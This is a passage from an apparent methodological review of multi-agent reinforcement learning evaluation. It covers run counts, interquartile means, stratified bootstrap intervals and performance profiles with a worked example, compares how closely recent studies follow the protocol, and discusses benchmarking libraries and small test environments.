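|---|---|
| Environments | more than one, each with a fixed set of tasks chosen by its designers |
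| Baselines | at least the best published method of the same kind, with equal computing effort for tuning |
| Training | 2 million steps for off-policy methods, 20 million for on-policy ones |
| Independent runs | 10 for each method and task |
| Evaluation during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score | average of 320 episodes played by the best joint policy found in training, rescaled to 0–1 on each task |
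| Summary | interquartile mean with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval, performance profile, probability of improvement |
| Reporting | all settings and code details, computing needs, results for every task, raw data and code, and runs that remove one component of the method at a time |

The training and evaluation figures come from common practice, mostly on SMAC. An off-policy run of 2 million steps has 200 evaluations, or one every 10,000 steps. At that interval, the 3 billion steps that Jha and colleagues used to train their Overcooked agents would need 300,000 evaluations, so studies with fast simulators have to evaluate less often.

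Ten runs are a compromise, because they can still leave a wide confidence interval. In the single-agent control tasks of *CRAX* (2026), the average width of the interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, but on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with ten. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more.

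Studies also need to report how agents choose actions during evaluation. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a cyber-defence benchmark, found that the same trained defenders scored −187 when they sampled actions from their policy and −552 when they always took the most probable one. Researchers had not disclosed which method they used for published scores.

### The statistics in a small example

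Suppose A and B each have four runs on two tasks, with scores already on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.475 |

The **interquartile mean** is the average score of the middle half of all runs. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of A's eight scores leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.55. B has a higher mean than A because of two perfect runs, but A has the higher interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because a few extreme runs can't dominate it and because it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

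A **stratified bootstrap interval** shows how much such a figure might change with other runs. The computer draws four scores at random from A's four on task 1, allowing repeats, and does the same for task 2. One draw might be 0.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, with an interquartile mean of 0.425. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that each task is resampled separately, so every draw has the same mix of tasks. The interval is about 0.23 to 0.60 for A and 0.40 to 0.85 for B. They overlap so much that these runs give little reason to prefer either method. A stricter comparison would compute an interval for the difference between A and B.

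A **performance profile** shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold:

| Share of runs above | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |

B never fails badly and sometimes succeeds completely, while A is more often moderately good. No single average shows this.

The interquartile mean can exclude the results that the claim about hidden information depends on. Suppose 4 of 20 tasks contain hidden information and A fails on all of them. These runs are the lowest fifth, so the average leaves them out and A can still look strong on the suite. The team should therefore calculate the interquartile mean separately for the tasks with and without hidden information.

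### How far recent papers follow the protocol

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how closely they follow these recommendations:

| Study | Runs per task | Uncertainty | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera and colleagues, audit of 37 tasks (2026) | 10 | 95% stratified bootstrap interval | tuned for each task |
| Atif and colleagues (2026) | 10 | 95% interval and significance tests | the same for all methods, not tuned for each |
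| *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) | 5 | 75% interval | mostly defaults or from original papers |
| Lee and colleagues, TABX (2026) | 5 | standard error | published with the code |

The audit follows the protocol most closely, and its main change was to evaluate agents every 5% of training. The bands in the last two studies look narrower than they would under the protocol. With five runs and roughly normal scores, a 95% interval is about twice as wide as a 75% interval and 2.8 times as wide as a band of one standard error on each side. Methods with clearly separate bands may therefore have overlapping 95% intervals.

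A study can follow the whole protocol and still not show coordination, because the protocol includes no runs with blind agents, agents without memory or unfamiliar partners. Atif and colleagues note that it also lacks a random baseline, but they found an error that a random baseline would miss. When several actions have the same value, the usual code for IQL takes the first in the list, while their central method chose among them at random. This difference made captures faster with IQL in five of six settings on the 8-by-8 grid. When both methods chose at random, captures were faster with the central method in five of the six. Both methods had beaten random opponents, even though the agents had never tried the action they rated best in most of the situations they met. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so this particular fault may not affect them, but other differences in defaults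 can.

### What the tools make easier

Training A and B in the same library removes many accidental differences between them. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) presents a library that keeps all settings in files separate from the code. Researchers list methods and tasks in one command, and the library runs every combination and can save the results in the format that Gorsane and colleagues' reporting tools use. At publication it had nine methods and covered SMACv2, Melting Pot, MPE and SISL, among others. But its first benchmark used three runs per task, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow.

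PyMARLzoo+, which the Piraeus team released with its comparison of eleven methods, adds 49 PettingZoo tasks, Overcooked and three smaller environments to an older library. A team can use it to compare two methods well beyond StarCraft without writing the code that connects them to each environment. The team still has to tune both methods, since the default settings may suit one better than the other.

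TABX makes it easier to build matched tasks, because researchers can change soldiers, terrain and opponents in a settings file or a graphical editor. Lee and colleagues built some battles in which each soldier's own view is enough and others in which enemies start out of sight or hidden in bushes. MAPPO's central critic estimated returns much more accurately than IPPO's critic in the battles with hidden enemies, but had little or no advantage in the others. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in three battles, including both that Lee and colleagues give as examples where each soldier's own view is enough.

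These battles would not be enough to support the claim about method A. They also differ in their soldiers and terrain, and there may be no soldier who sees the hidden enemies at the start, in which case no one has anything to pass on to a teammate. The team could use the editor to place one scout where it sees the enemies, then make a copy of that battle in which every soldier sees them, though the results would still cover only combat.

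### The case for a few simple environments

The full design takes a lot of computation. For each task, IPPO needs training with and without observations, and A and B each need training in three versions (normal, without memory, and with the other network arrangement). With ten runs of each, that is 80 runs per task, or 2,560 for 16 matched pairs of tasks. These runs would take about a year and a half of machine time on foraging tasks and almost 18 years on PettingZoo's image-based games, based on the average training times that the Piraeus team reported for QMIX and MAPPO, though running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

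Simple environments are also better for finding mistakes. If agents can't learn a game as easy as Prison, the code is probably wrong, and the team finds out in minutes. Small tasks can isolate one cause. Atif and colleagues could trace their reversal to the tie rule because their agents stored every value in a table the researchers could inspect. Cardei and colleagues left out path-finding and collisions so that bad job choices would be easy to see. Established small tasks such as Simple Spread also let a team check its baselines against earlier work, provided the version and settings match.

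*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls simple coordination tasks "too small for strong claims". That is right for rankings of methods, but some claims need only one case. One task in which agents demonstrably learn to signal without a message channel is enough to show that they can. One counterexample is also enough to refute a universal claim. In the Prediction Game, for example, blind agents earn a high return without modelling their partners, so a high return does not always show that agents model their partners.

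Results from a small environment can't show that an advantage will grow, or even persist, in a larger one. On the 5-by-5 grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, having both predators act on the best joint action reduced the time Atif and colleagues' central method took to catch prey from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the 8-by-8 grid, with the same number of training episodes, the same change made the predators slower to catch prey in every setting.
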